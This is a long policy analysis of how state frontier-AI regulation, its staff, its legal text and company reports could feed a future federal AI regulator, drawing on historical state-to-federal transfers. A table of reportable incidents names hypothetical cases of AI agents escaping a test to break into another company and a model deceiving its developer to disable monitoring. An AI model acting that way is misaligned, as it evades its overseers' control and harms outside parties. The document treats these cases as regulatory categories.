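If Congress creates a federal AI regulator, as the main bills of December 2026 would, that regulator will need trained staff, workable legal wording and records of how companies have behaved. *Climate Policy Havens* (Farber, 2025) describes how states that favored climate action prepared for Trump's return by trying to limit the damage to federal policy and protect their own power to act. A refuge for AI policy would have to do more, because the federal government would eventually have to use what the states had kept.

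Four earlier cases, which are not a random sample, give some idea of when state policy and staff move to Washington. In three well-known cases, unemployment insurance, car emissions and health insurance, federal law followed state law. In the fourth, mortgage lending, a federal agency overrode the states.

### New York, Wisconsin and the New Deal

Franklin Roosevelt was governor of New York before he became president in March 1933, and he brought state officials with him to Washington. Frances Perkins, the state's industrial commissioner, became Secretary of Labor at once. Harry Hopkins had run New York's Temporary Emergency Relief Administration, which the state created in 1931 to help the unemployed. In May 1933 Roosevelt put him in charge of a federal agency that paid for similar relief across the country. Hopkins had worked in the state program for less than two years, but few people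 in Washington had any experience with that kind of work.

These moves were quick because the governor who had appointed both officials won the presidency. Nobody had to design a transfer program or persuade the new administration that state experience was useful.

The economist John R. Commons devised a bill to provide unemployment benefits, and Wisconsin legislators introduced it at every session from 1921. They passed a version in 1932, according to the Social Welfare History Project's *Early History of Unemployment Insurance*. Other states considered similar laws but feared that the cost would disadvantage their employers against competitors elsewhere.

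Officials from Wisconsin then helped write the federal Social Security Act. Arthur Altmeyer, a follower of Commons who had worked in the state government, was an assistant secretary of labor by 1934. On July 24 of that year he offered his former colleague Edwin Witte the job of running the staff of Roosevelt's Committee on Economic Security, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Social Security at 75 rooted in the Wisconsin Idea*. Witte had led the Wisconsin legislature's research service for eleven years and was acting director of the state's new unemployment compensation division. According to the Wisconsin Historical Society, he brought a student, Wilbur Cohen, as his research assistant. Roosevelt signed the act on August 14, 1935.

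The act used a tax credit to address the fear of competition. It taxed payrolls at 1 percent in 1936, 2 percent in 1937 and 3 percent after that. According to the Social Security Administration, employers could subtract what they paid into a state unemployment scheme, up to 90 percent of the federal tax.

A factory with a payroll of $100,000 in 1938 would have owed $3,000 in federal tax. If its state had an approved scheme, it might have paid $2,700 to the state and only $300 to Washington; otherwise, it would have paid all $3,000 to Washington. A state that refused to act would therefore have saved its employers nothing and left its workers without benefits. Every state had passed a law by the end of June 1937, according to the chronology in *Social Security 1935-1941*.

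The credit also allowed Wisconsin to keep its scheme, which gave each employer a separate account. An early version of the federal bill required states to pool all contributions in one fund, but the Senate Finance Committee (1935) deleted that requirement so that states could choose their own type of scheme. States still run unemployment insurance, and federal grants pay for much of the administration.

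But the experts who moved to Washington had limited freedom. Perkins had already sponsored a bill with the same kind of tax credit in February 1934, which stalled in Congress. *‘Social Security’ Under the New Deal*, a critical account in The Nation, says that the committee's staff had more freedom on old-age pensions because Perkins had no favorite plan for those. Wisconsin also had almost no data on whether its design worked, since it paid its first unemployment benefit in August 1936, a year after Roosevelt signed the federal act.

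Frontier AI laws depend less on this kind of federal help. A factory could avoid Wisconsin's costs by moving to Illinois, but a developer that moves from San Francisco to Texas still has to follow SB 53 if it does business in California.

### California's vehicle emission rules

In 1959 California's legislature told the state's director of public health to set limits on vehicle exhaust by February 1960. A separate state board then tested devices that might meet the limits, as Kennedy and Weekes explain in *Control of Automobile Emissions*. At first the board had to certify two different devices before either became compulsory. Critics objected that if the state had held back the Salk polio vaccine until a rival appeared, many more children would have caught polio. Legislators later let the board require a single device if its maker licensed other manufacturers and the device cost no more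 than $65, needed no more than $15 of maintenance a year and lasted at least 50,000 miles.

California therefore had years of experience when Congress authorized federal vehicle standards in 1965. The first federal standards, for 1968 models, closely followed California's. By 1967 several other states were preparing their own, according to the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*. Carmakers asked for a single national rule, and Congress largely agreed. *Public Law 90-148* (1967), enacted on November 21, barred states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles.

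The law made an exception for any state that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had. The federal government had to waive the ban for California if the state met certain conditions. Representative John Moss called the state's work "a unique laboratory" whose results would benefit the whole country.

California nearly lost this exception. Representative John Dingell of Michigan, an ally of the carmakers, proposed that federal rules preempt the state's, and a House committee removed the waiver from the bill. California's members of Congress from both parties jointly opposed this, and the full House restored the waiver by a wide margin, according to Stanford University's *California's vehicle emissions fight continues a 50-year struggle*. Governor Ronald Reagan praised their "united front". The state's delegation is less united on AI. Jay Obernolte, one of its Republicans,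 co-wrote the June 2026 draft that would have suspended SB 53.

Congress gave the states more freedom over vehicle emissions standards in 1977. It let California set a weaker standard for one pollutant in exchange for a stricter one for another, if its standards together protected health at least as well as the federal rules. It also let other states adopt California's standards, but only if they copied them exactly and gave carmakers two years' notice. In 1990 it added that no state could take any action that forced companies to build a "third vehicle", different from both the federal and the Californian versions. Carmakers had wanted a single standard and feared having to meet 51, but these rules left them with two.

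This compromise kept California's regulators at work. The state had received more than 100 waivers by August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2024). Legal Planet's *Have We Begun the Third Age of Climate Law?* (2023) says that the Obama administration followed California's direction when it wrote climate rules for vehicles.

A state with a waiver still depends on the federal government. The first Trump administration revoked California's waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions canceling three newer waivers, including one for the state's phase-out of new gasoline cars, and California sued. Its regulators kept their jobs, but they could no longer count on enforcing some of their most important rules.

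#### Mary Nichols and Steven Cliff

Mary Nichols is the best-known person to have worked in both state and federal air regulation. She led the California Air Resources Board, which sets the state's vehicle standards, until the early 1980s. In July 1993 the Clinton administration named her to run the air and radiation office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attorney Appointed Head of Division of the EPA*. She left the EPA in 1997. According to Claremont McKenna College, she led the state board again from 2007 to 2020.

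Nichols spent ten years away from the board before she joined the EPA and another ten after she left it. In the first period, she worked as a consultant, managed a campaign for governor and opened the Los Angeles office of an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, according to Legal Planet's *Mary Nichols*. Nonprofit groups and universities can therefore preserve expertise too, although people who work there lose their access to confidential information.

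Steven Cliff moved to Washington more directly. He was deputy executive officer of the California board from 2017 to 2021, then joined the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets federal fuel economy rules. He was its acting head for 16 months before the Senate confirmed him. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NHTSA Administrator Cliff Leaving 3 Months After Senate Confirmation* reports that the board announced his return less than three months after his confirmation. The California Air Resources Board's *Chair Randolph announces appointment of Dr. Steven Cliff as CARB’s Executive Officer* presents his experience in both governments as a qualification for the state board's top staff job.

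Cliff could return because California had a large, permanent agency with senior technical posts. Cal OES has asked for only two posts for SB 53, so if one specialist left for Washington, the agency would lose half of its AI staff, and the specialist might find no vacancy on returning.

### Massachusetts and the Affordable Care Act

The Massachusetts health law became federal policy faster than the other state policies. Governor Mitt Romney, a Republican, signed it in April 2006. It required most adults to have health insurance, subsidized insurance for people with low incomes, and created the Connector, a marketplace where people could compare plans. In March 2010 President Barack Obama signed the Affordable Care Act, which did the same nationally.

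Most of the people who brought the idea to Washington were not career state officials. Jonathan Gruber, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had estimated the plan's costs for the state and sat on the Connector's board. He later did similar modeling for the Obama administration. John McDonough led Health Care for All, a Boston advocacy group, before advising a Senate committee that wrote part of the federal bill.

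Congress had better evidence than in 1935. By 2008, fewer than 3 percent of Massachusetts residents were uninsured, according to a state survey. But the state had started with unusually few uninsured people, so nobody could be sure the same rules would work as well in Texas. Massachusetts had also relied on federal money from the beginning. It stood to lose about $385 million a year in Medicaid funds unless it shifted spending from hospitals to insurance.

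A Republican governor signed the state law, but no Republican in either chamber of Congress voted for the final federal bill. The Illinois House's unanimous vote for SB 315 may be an equally poor predictor of what Republicans in Congress would accept.

The federal act let states run their own marketplaces, so the Connector survived. But it had to replace its website to meet the new federal rules, and the replacement failed when it opened in October 2013. Massachusetts had run a working marketplace for more than six years, and it temporarily lost much of its ability to do so because Washington had adopted its idea. New York could face a smaller version of this problem if a federal regulator required a different format from the one its new AI registration portal uses.

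### The federal override of state lending laws

North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory mortgage lending in 1999, and many states followed. These laws restricted practices such as penalties for early repayment and lending without checking whether the borrower could repay. A 1994 federal law covered only the most expensive loans, and by the early 2000s lenders made almost no loans that it covered.

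The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began to exempt them from the state laws. In August 2003 it announced that Georgia's law did not apply to National City, a national bank. In February 2004 it issued a general rule exempting national banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws. In 2007 the Supreme Court sided with a subsidiary of Wachovia, another national bank, in a related case. Federal banking law gave the OCC a firmer basis for exempting banks from state laws than any agency now has for overriding SB 53.

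#### How the study measured the effect

The override's effect is hard to separate from that of the mortgage boom, because many lenders became more careless at the same time. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) tries to separate them by using the fact that the override covered only some lenders. Independent mortgage companies, which are not banks, still had to follow state law. The override also made little difference to national banks in states without strict lending laws.

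The researchers matched loan records from mortgage-backed securities with federal data on which agency supervised each lender. This gave them 2.5 million loans made from 2002 to 2006, which they narrowed to about 1.1 million ordinary 30-year mortgages from national banks and independent companies. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and about 23 percent of the loans met that definition.

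They then compared the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of no default), adjusting for factors such as borrowers' credit scores, debts, house prices and local unemployment. The calculation for fixed-rate refinancing loans went as follows.

1. Before the override, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 0.653 times as high in strict states as in other states, or about 35 percent lower.
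2. After the override, they were about 0.86 times as high, or 14 percent lower. The ratio had risen by roughly 32 percent.
3. Independent companies' loans in strict states had also become riskier compared with the same baseline, by roughly 10 percent. The researchers treated this as the general trend.
4. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20. The override was therefore associated with a 20 percent increase in the odds of default beyond the general trend.

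The result was much weaker for other loans. For adjustable-rate refinancing, the extra increase was 1.2 percent for loans made in 2004 and disappeared for those made in 2005 and 2006. National banks' loans for buying homes did about as well as the trend or slightly better. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because many state laws mainly covered refinancing, so the override removed less protection from home buyers.

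A separate comparison supports the explanation that banks changed what they sold. Before the override, the odds that a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing loan had a risky feature were 67 percent lower in strict states than elsewhere. For loans made in 2005 and 2006, they were 50 percent lower. The odds in strict states relative to those elsewhere thus rose by about half for national banks, but by less than a fifth for independent companies.

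#### How much the study proves

The study gives good evidence of harm for only one of the four loan types, though it draws a general conclusion about default risk. It also left out loans that had ended before December 2006, including early foreclosures. The group of national banks changed over time, because some banks, including JPMorgan Chase and HSBC, switched to national charters after the override, and national banks bought independent mortgage companies. Part of the increase may therefore come from risky lenders moving into the exempt group, although that too would be a consequence of the override.

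Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010) discloses that a program for state attorneys general at Columbia Law School funded the study. Attorneys general had a stake in the result because preemption had taken away some of their power. But critics could check the study's method, and a journal published a version of it in 2012.

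The override also shifted risky lending toward national banks. The Center for Responsible Lending reports that their share of high-cost lending in strict states rose from 9 percent in 2004 to 20 percent in 2007. State officials kept their laws and staff, but their authority covered a shrinking share of the market.

Congress adopted many of the states' protections in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, eleven years after North Carolina's law. According to DeBold, the act's mortgage provisions mostly repeated rules that many states already had. The act also made it harder for the OCC to override state consumer laws. The states had preserved legal text that Congress could use, but Congress adopted it after the financial crisis had begun and people had already lost their homes.

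### Whether local laws lead to higher-level laws

A few famous cases cannot show how often policies move upward. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden 2006) tested this with smoking rules, which many cities adopted before their states did. Each new city law might make a state law more likely (a snowball effect), because legislators can see that the policy works and businesses may want the same rule everywhere. But city laws might also reduce demand for a state law (a pressure valve effect), because the people who care most about restricting smoking may stop asking the state for help once they have won in their own cities.

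Shipan and Volden studied three kinds of law in all 50 states and every city with more than 50,000 residents from 1975 to 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes outside full packages. For each year in which a state lacked one of these laws, they recorded whether it adopted one and what share of its people already lived under a city rule. They also controlled for other influences, including neighboring states' laws, the tobacco industry and the politics of the state government.

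Across all states, city laws had no clear effect, apparently because the two effects canceled out. A pattern appeared when the researchers separated states by how professional their legislatures were. The measure of professionalism combines legislators' pay, staff and time in session, relative to Congress, which would score 1.

In their model, city smoking laws made a state law more likely only in states that scored above about 0.32. If city rules covered another 10 percent of a state's population, the modeled odds of a state law in a given year would fall by about 27 percent in a state that scored 0.1 and rise by about 28 percent in one that scored 0.5. The average score was only 0.2, and the pressure valve effect, in which city laws make a state law less likely, was the stronger one in just over half the states.

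Restaurant laws show this most clearly. In states that paid their legislators nothing, the yearly chance of passing a restaurant law fell from 4 percent to almost zero as the share of the population covered by city rules rose from zero to half. In states that paid legislators $70,000, the chance rose from less than 2 percent to more than 16 percent. Strong health groups seemed to have a similar effect to well-paid legislators, but in separate analyses of each kind of law, the result was statistically clear only for cigarette sales.

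Most states now ban smoking in restaurants, but Congress has never passed a national ban. This is a reason to doubt that there will be a strong snowball effect for AI, although a simple reading would predict one because Congress has more staff and longer sessions than any state legislature. Shipan and Volden, who studied smoking bans, also caution that movement from states to Washington is difficult to study because there is only one national government.

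State AI laws may also reduce pressure for a federal law more than smoking laws do. A smoking rule in Chicago did not protect waiters in other cities, whereas SB 53 provides some benefit to people in every state, so they have less reason to ask Congress to act.

National debate can also influence state policy. Pamela McCann, Shipan and Volden later studied how states respond when national politicians discuss an issue. According to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*, national debate made a state law less likely in states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies. Legislators there may have hoped that Congress would solve the problem. The long argument in Congress over AI could have the same effect in states that have not yet acted, even if Congress passes nothing.

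### Why industry sometimes asks for federal law

Companies trying to escape state laws can help bring about federal ones. *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007) calls this defensive preemption theory. An industry that opposes all regulation may still prefer one federal rule to several strict or inconsistent state rules, so it lobbies for a federal ceiling. The paper credits the insight to Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, who had argued twenty years earlier that the car and soft coal industries helped bring about the first important federal air pollution laws for this reason.

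DeShazo and Freeman also explained why opposing interest groups might go to Congress at the same time. They used a case study of climate policy, not a statistical test. States were limiting emissions from cars and power plants, and industry wanted uniform rules. Environmental groups were dissatisfied too, because a few states could not do enough about a global problem. DeShazo and Freeman say state laws have hit "the regulatory sweet spot" when both groups want federal action.

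The article predicted that Congress would probably soon create a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Climate Legislation Federalism Choices* describes versions of later bills that would have suspended state cap-and-trade programs for six years but left states free to regulate emissions more strictly in other ways. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but the Senate never did. Hsu wrote in *Environmental Law Without Congress* that Congress had passed no meaningful environmental law since 1990. In 2022 Congress approved large subsidies for clean energy but did not cap emissions.

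Defensive preemption explains why interest groups ask for a federal law better than it predicts whether they will get one. In the climate debate, both sides wanted Congress to act, but they wanted different laws. Similarly, many AI companies and many safety groups favor national rules but disagree about whether states should be able to set stricter ones.

The theory also suggests that because states have copied one another, AI developers have less reason than carmakers did in 1967 to accept strict federal rules in return for relief from state ones. Carmakers feared many different standards, while AI developers face three similar laws. A state that adopted very different requirements might do more to push companies toward Congress, but it would also give them a better argument for a federal ceiling on state rules.

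Companies that seek a federal law cannot control what happens to it later. In 1970, three years after Congress protected carmakers from most state standards, it was considering whether to require a 90 percent cut in emissions by 1975. The president of General Motors wrote to the Senate that this was "not technologically possible" in the time allowed. Congress required the cut anyway, and the company met it a couple of years late.

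### How far the cases apply to AI

People remember the successful transfers partly because they are better documented. The Social Security Act has official histories, and universities celebrate the alumni who wrote it, but a state bill that died in committee or a state program that Washington ignored leaves little record. Several states considered unemployment insurance before 1935 and failed to pass it, and northeastern states have capped power plant emissions since 2009 without producing a national cap. Nobody has counted all such attempts, so these cases can show how a transfer happens but not how likely one is.

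| Case | People who moved | Legal text | Data | State organization | Time to federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Deal | Perkins, Hopkins, Altmeyer, Witte and Cohen | Wisconsin's idea, with a new federal tax credit | Almost none on benefits | State schemes continued | 3 years after Wisconsin's law, 14 after its first bill |
| Vehicle emissions | Nichols and Cliff, decades later | First federal limits close to California's | Tests of control devices | State board continued under a waiver | 6 years after California's 1959 law |
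| Health insurance | Outside experts such as Gruber and McDonough | Insurance requirement, subsidies and marketplace | Coverage figures and cost models | Connector continued | 4 years |
| Mortgage lending | No well-known moves | Many state protections, in 2010 | Loan records, studied mostly after the crisis | State offices lost authority over national banks | 11 years after North Carolina's law |

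None of these cases involved a state office itself moving to Washington. States that kept real power did so because Congress left them a continuing job, such as running unemployment programs or setting a second standard for cars.

If a federal AI law followed SB 53 as quickly as the Affordable Care Act followed the Massachusetts law, Congress would pass it in about August 2029. At Wisconsin's pace, counted from the first bill, Congress would pass it around 2038. Car engines changed slowly enough that Nichols's knowledge stayed useful through a decade away from government. But Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos only seven months after Newsom signed SB 53, and someone who last examined a frontier model in 2026 may know little about those of 2029. Knowledge of how companies write misleading reports will probably stay useful longer than knowledge of any particular model.

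The Social Security Act had to reach employers nationwide, while a federal frontier AI regulator might start with about six developers and could take over a state's files in weeks. But those developers compete to hire the people who understand the files, and they can coordinate their lobbying more easily than thousands of employers could. If a federal law overrode state law for all of them at once, researchers would have no unaffected group, such as the independent mortgage companies, to compare them with.

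Most of what companies send to state AI offices is confidential, so members of Congress deciding whether to copy the state laws will have much less public evidence of their effects than they had for health insurance. Massachusetts could publish the number of people without insurance. Ding and colleagues could study 1.1 million loans because lenders and investors kept detailed records that outsiders could obtain. A new federal AI regulator, however, could inherit some of the incident reports sent to the states.

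## Ways to move state AI expertise back to the federal government

A new federal AI regulator could borrow staff from state offices, hire them permanently, or appoint the heads of those offices to political posts. It could also copy state law, collect state records, or let approved states do part of its work. Federal law already provides for most of the staff moves, but agencies have rarely borrowed people from states in large numbers.

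### Borrowing state employees

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow an employee from a state, or lend one, for "work of mutual concern", in the words of the U.S. Code. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more. The state and the employee both have to agree. The parties sign a written agreement and don't need approval from the Office of Personnel Management, according to its guidance page *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

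eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* requires a state employee to have spent at least 90 days in a career job before an assignment. OPM also excludes anyone on a temporary or fixed-term appointment, which would rule out the ten-month technologists whom Soto and Downing want New Jersey and Virginia to hire. A state that hopes to lend specialists to the federal government in 2029 therefore has to give them permanent posts well before then.

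The borrowed employee can take a temporary federal appointment, with a federal salary, or stay on the state payroll and work for the federal agency on detail. For a detail, the two governments negotiate whether the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that the side that benefits more pay the larger share. Under the U.S. Code, if the state salary is below the proper federal rate for the work, the agency must make up the difference.

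Federal agencies rarely borrow staff this way. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined four agencies that seemed likely to use assignments often: the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration. Each took in fewer than 100 people a year from 2016 to 2020, less than 1 percent of its civilian workforce. Officials said that borrowing someone was faster than hiring, but that many managers had never heard of the program.

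According to GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989), federal agencies had mainly used these assignments since 1975 to bring in university staff rather than state officials. A University of California researcher who advises Cal OES would fit that pattern better than a Cal OES analyst.

Finding volunteers may be easier than placing them. A separate federal program lets cybersecurity staff work at another agency for six to twelve months. MeriTalk reports that agencies advertised at least 106 positions and received 634 applications between 2023 and 2026, but only eight people served.

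### Three specialists from an office of twelve

Suppose that in March 2029 a state AI office has twelve employees. Six are technical specialists, each of whom follows one large developer, and the rest are lawyers, investigators and administrators. The state lends three specialists to CAISI for two years. Each costs $240,000 a year in pay and benefits, so the three cost $1.44 million over the two years.

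If CAISI reimburses the full cost, it pays $720,000 a year, about 5 percent of its working budget in 2026. The state can then spend its own $720,000 on replacements. If CAISI reimburses half, the state can afford to replace only one specialist full time and another half time. If CAISI pays nothing, the state has to find new money or leave the work to the three specialists who stayed.

Even with full reimbursement, the office would lose 27 of 72 months of specialist work if each replacement took nine months to find, as DIGIT's first full-time employee did. Until the replacements arrived, each remaining specialist would have to follow two developers. In March 2031 the office would have nine specialists for six posts, unless it had hired the replacements on two-year contracts.

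CAISI would get three people who had read companies' confidential risk summaries for years and knew which companies gave vague answers. They could lead projects, but OPM does not let borrowed staff write federal employees' performance ratings. They might also need training in running tests, because they may only have read about them.

The state would benefit mainly after its specialists returned. Someone who has tested unreleased models at CAISI can better judge whether a company's account of its own tests is plausible. Returning specialists could not share classified details, though, and federal ethics law generally bars former staff, including people on detail, from trying to influence an agency on a specific matter they handled there. A specialist who tested one company's model probably could not press CAISI about that test on the state's behalf. Energy Department officials told GAO that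 such restrictions had led some candidates to turn down assignments.

CAISI expects people to work in person and has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. A specialist from Albany or Chicago would have to relocate, but a Californian might be able to join without moving across the country.

The state could reduce the damage by lending specialists one at a time or part time, which OPM allows. It could also call them back, since either government can end an assignment at any time, though it should give 30 days' notice where possible.

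### Why assignments would not protect federal staff

Federal staff can also be assigned to states, so CAISI could lend its testers to California. This wouldn't reliably shelter them from federal cuts, because the head of the federal agency has to approve the assignment and can cancel it.

A tester on assignment in Sacramento would still hold a federal job, which a layoff at NIST could eliminate. The assignment would then end automatically under the rules published by eCFR. A tester who kept the job would have to promise to work for the federal government afterward for as long as the assignment had lasted. Political appointees cannot take part. California could protect a federal expert from layoffs only by hiring that person.

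### Permanent hiring and political appointments

Federal agencies can hire faster under direct-hire authority, which lets them skip much of the normal competition when they have a severe shortage of candidates. NIST used this authority in one job notice for research engineers and scientists on CAISI's Agent Security team. A state specialist could apply like anyone else and might start within a few months.

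The main obstacle in late 2026 was a lack of open posts. As of September 30, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring. The center had earlier invited outside experts to get involved in other ways, for example as guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

People hired permanently could also lose their jobs in the next round of cuts. New federal employees usually begin on probation, and NIST dismissed probationary employees in March 2025. A state employee on loan would have a job to return to, while a specialist who had resigned from DIGIT to join CAISI might not.

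Political appointments suit leaders. A new president can fill many advisory posts on the first day, but an official who needs Senate confirmation may wait months. A political appointment could let the head of a state AI office help design a federal regulator quickly, as Perkins and Hopkins helped design labor and relief policy in 1933. However, the appointee would generally leave with the president and bring only one person's experience.

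### Copying state definitions

Congress can copy a state's legal text without the state's permission, as the drafters of the FRONTIER Act did in July 2026. How long this takes depends on when a bill can pass. Legislators would first have to decide which state definitions still work.

The 10^26 threshold may need changing. CSIS cites Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power AI models use. In May 2026 Epoch listed only three models above the threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Companies rarely publish these figures, so the true number above the threshold was probably higher, and a regulator relying on public estimates would not know which models the law covered.

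Congress could keep the threshold and let the regulator add dangerous models that fall below it. The European Union's AI Office already has a similar power. Michigan's pending bill would instead use spending, covering a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on computing for all its models over the previous year. This could cover a cheap but capable model from a company that had spent heavily on the experiments behind it.

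The Hugging Face hack showed that the states' definition of an incident is too narrow in other ways, and federal agencies have since written a different one. In October 2026, CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The title follows a September order from Trump that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

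The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an AI agent takes without instruction and that breaks the limits or oversight its operator imposed. The action can count even if nobody is hurt, but not if the operator or an attacker told the agent to take it.

| Event | Reportable under the state laws? | A control incident under the federal guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and break into another company; nobody is hurt | Usually not | Yes |
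| A terrorist uses a model's expert help to make a biological weapon that kills 60 people | Yes | Probably not, because the model followed instructions |
| A model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, outside a test, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| A spy copies a model's weights; nobody is hurt | No | No |

A federal law that combined the two definitions would cover every event in the table except the spy's theft. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have covered the theft as well.

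Congress could also set reporting deadlines by type of harm. According to CSIS, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. This is more complicated than New York's 72-hour deadline, but it gives companies longer to investigate some types of incident.

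### Sending company reports to Washington

California's attorney general and Cal OES may send the federal government reports of critical safety incidents and reports from AI company employees, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. They could do this within a day of receiving a report. But the law does not mention sending the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and it requires Cal OES to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". Cal OES therefore probably could not give CAISI the summaries unless the company agreed or legislators amended the law.

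The New York State Legislature's text allows DIGIT to share the summaries too. If four developers each file every quarter from the start of 2027, DIGIT will have 40 summaries by the end of June 2029. A new federal regulator could use them to see how each company's account of its risks had changed over two and a half years, which the companies' current documents would not show.

Incident reports can be so short that a state official's notes on what the company said in later calls may be more useful. If the three states kept these notes in a common format from the beginning, federal staff could search them without first reconciling three filing systems.

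#### Confidentiality after the transfer

The federal Freedom of Information Act, not the state's exemption, would apply to a federal agency's copy of a report, but that act has its own exemption for confidential business information. Federal law also makes it a crime for federal employees, including state employees on detail, to disclose trade secrets without authorization. A California specialist on loan to CAISI would probably also have to keep the contents of the state's risk summaries from colleagues there.

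Companies may worry more about officials with legal access to the reports, especially after the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. A company that expected Cal OES to forward everything might write as little as the law allowed.

State offices could address this by forwarding a report only when a federal agency could act on it, or by first agreeing in writing on who may read it. They could also ask for federal test results in return. The federal government has not yet set up such an exchange. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed sharing incident information as future work. The bulletin also called for clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users, but did not mention state agencies.

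### When a federal report can replace a state report

California and New York both let companies follow a federal standard instead of the state's incident-reporting rules, through a four-step process.

1. The state office adopts a regulation that names a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal reporting standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and the document must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
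2. A company tells the office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. The company then satisfies the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates state law.
4. If the federal standard stops qualifying, the office must revoke its regulation, and the state's own rules apply again.

These clauses could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. Suppose Cal OES designated a CAISI guidance document and a large developer chose to follow it. If the developer then failed to report an incident, California's attorney general could seek a penalty, although CAISI could not.

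After Hochul signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, the law firm Davis Polk noted that no federal standard for reporting incidents existed. The October guidance could serve as one because "Notify Government" is one of its ten practices. But it probably isn't equivalent as written, since its definition leaves out some events that the states cover, such as a terrorist's use of a model. CAISI could fix this without waiting for Congress by adding the states' categories to a later version.

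New York is better protected than California if a federal office takes over incident reporting and later closes. Under New York's law, a company that follows a federal standard must send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to the federal government. California's law has no such rule, so if Cal OES accepted a federal standard, it could stop receiving incident reports from the largest companies and would have no recent ones on file when the federal office closed. Its officials could avoid this by refusing to accept any standard until the federal agency promised to share the reports.

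The return to state rules might also take time. Suppose federal agencies withdrew their guidance on March 1, 2030, and Cal OES did not revoke its regulation until June 1. For those three months, a company could argue that it was obeying California law by following the withdrawn guidance. DIGIT could face the same delay, but it would already hold copies of the earlier reports.

### Letting states run part of a federal program

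Congress has sometimes set national rules and let states enforce them. Workplace safety and radioactive materials are two long-running examples.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets a state submit its own plan to the Department of Labor. The state must show that its rules will be at least as effective as the federal ones, that its inspectors can enter workplaces, and that it has enough qualified staff and money. After the department approves the plan, federal inspectors can keep working alongside the state's for at least three years while the department checks the state's performance. The department can then leave enforcement to the state. The department pays up to half the cost of the plan. Twenty-one states, including California, run plans that cover private employers.

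The department continues to review each plan and can withdraw its approval after a hearing. The state can challenge that decision in court. In 1991 a fire at a chicken processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 workers, who could not escape because doors were locked. Federal inspectors then resumed part of the enforcement work in the state.

A 1959 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act lets a governor sign an agreement with the federal government for the state to regulate some radioactive materials. The governor certifies that the state has an adequate program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then gives up its authority over materials such as those that hospitals and factories use, but continues to regulate nuclear power plants. About 40 states have agreements, including California, New York and Illinois. Teams of NRC and state staff review each program every few years. The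 NRC can suspend or end an agreement, and a state can ask to give its program back, as Idaho did in 1991.

| | Workplace safety plans | NRC agreements |
|---|---|---|
| State rules | Can be stricter than federal rules | Must be compatible with federal rules, and sometimes nearly identical |
| Federal role after the handover | Can enforce alongside the state at first | Gives up authority over the materials in the agreement |
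| Money | Federal government pays up to half | States mostly pay, often through fees on license holders |

Workplace plans would protect AI safety rules better than NRC agreements if a later administration weakened the federal rules, because a state could keep its stricter version. AI companies would probably prefer something closer to the NRC agreements, which limit differences among states.

Either arrangement could reduce states' independence. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety law preempted Illinois's training and licensing rules for hazardous waste workers because the federal government had its own standard and had not approved a state plan. If Congress copied this system for AI, a state might need federal approval to keep enforcing an existing AI law.

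#### What an AI version would need

CAISI has no power over companies that it could delegate to a state, so Congress would first have to create binding federal duties and then decide which state supervises which company. Location can't settle that question as it would for a factory, because people use the same AI model in every state. If each developer answered to the state where it had its headquarters, California would supervise OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while New York might have no large developer to supervise.

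Congress could divide the work by task instead. Federal staff would test models, especially where tests involve classified information, and states would check companies' frameworks, audits and incident reports. One state could take the lead on each developer and share its findings with the others. Insurance regulators, including DIGIT's parent department, already do this for groups of companies that operate in many states. Illinois's emergency management agency also has useful experience from running the program under the state's NRC agreement.

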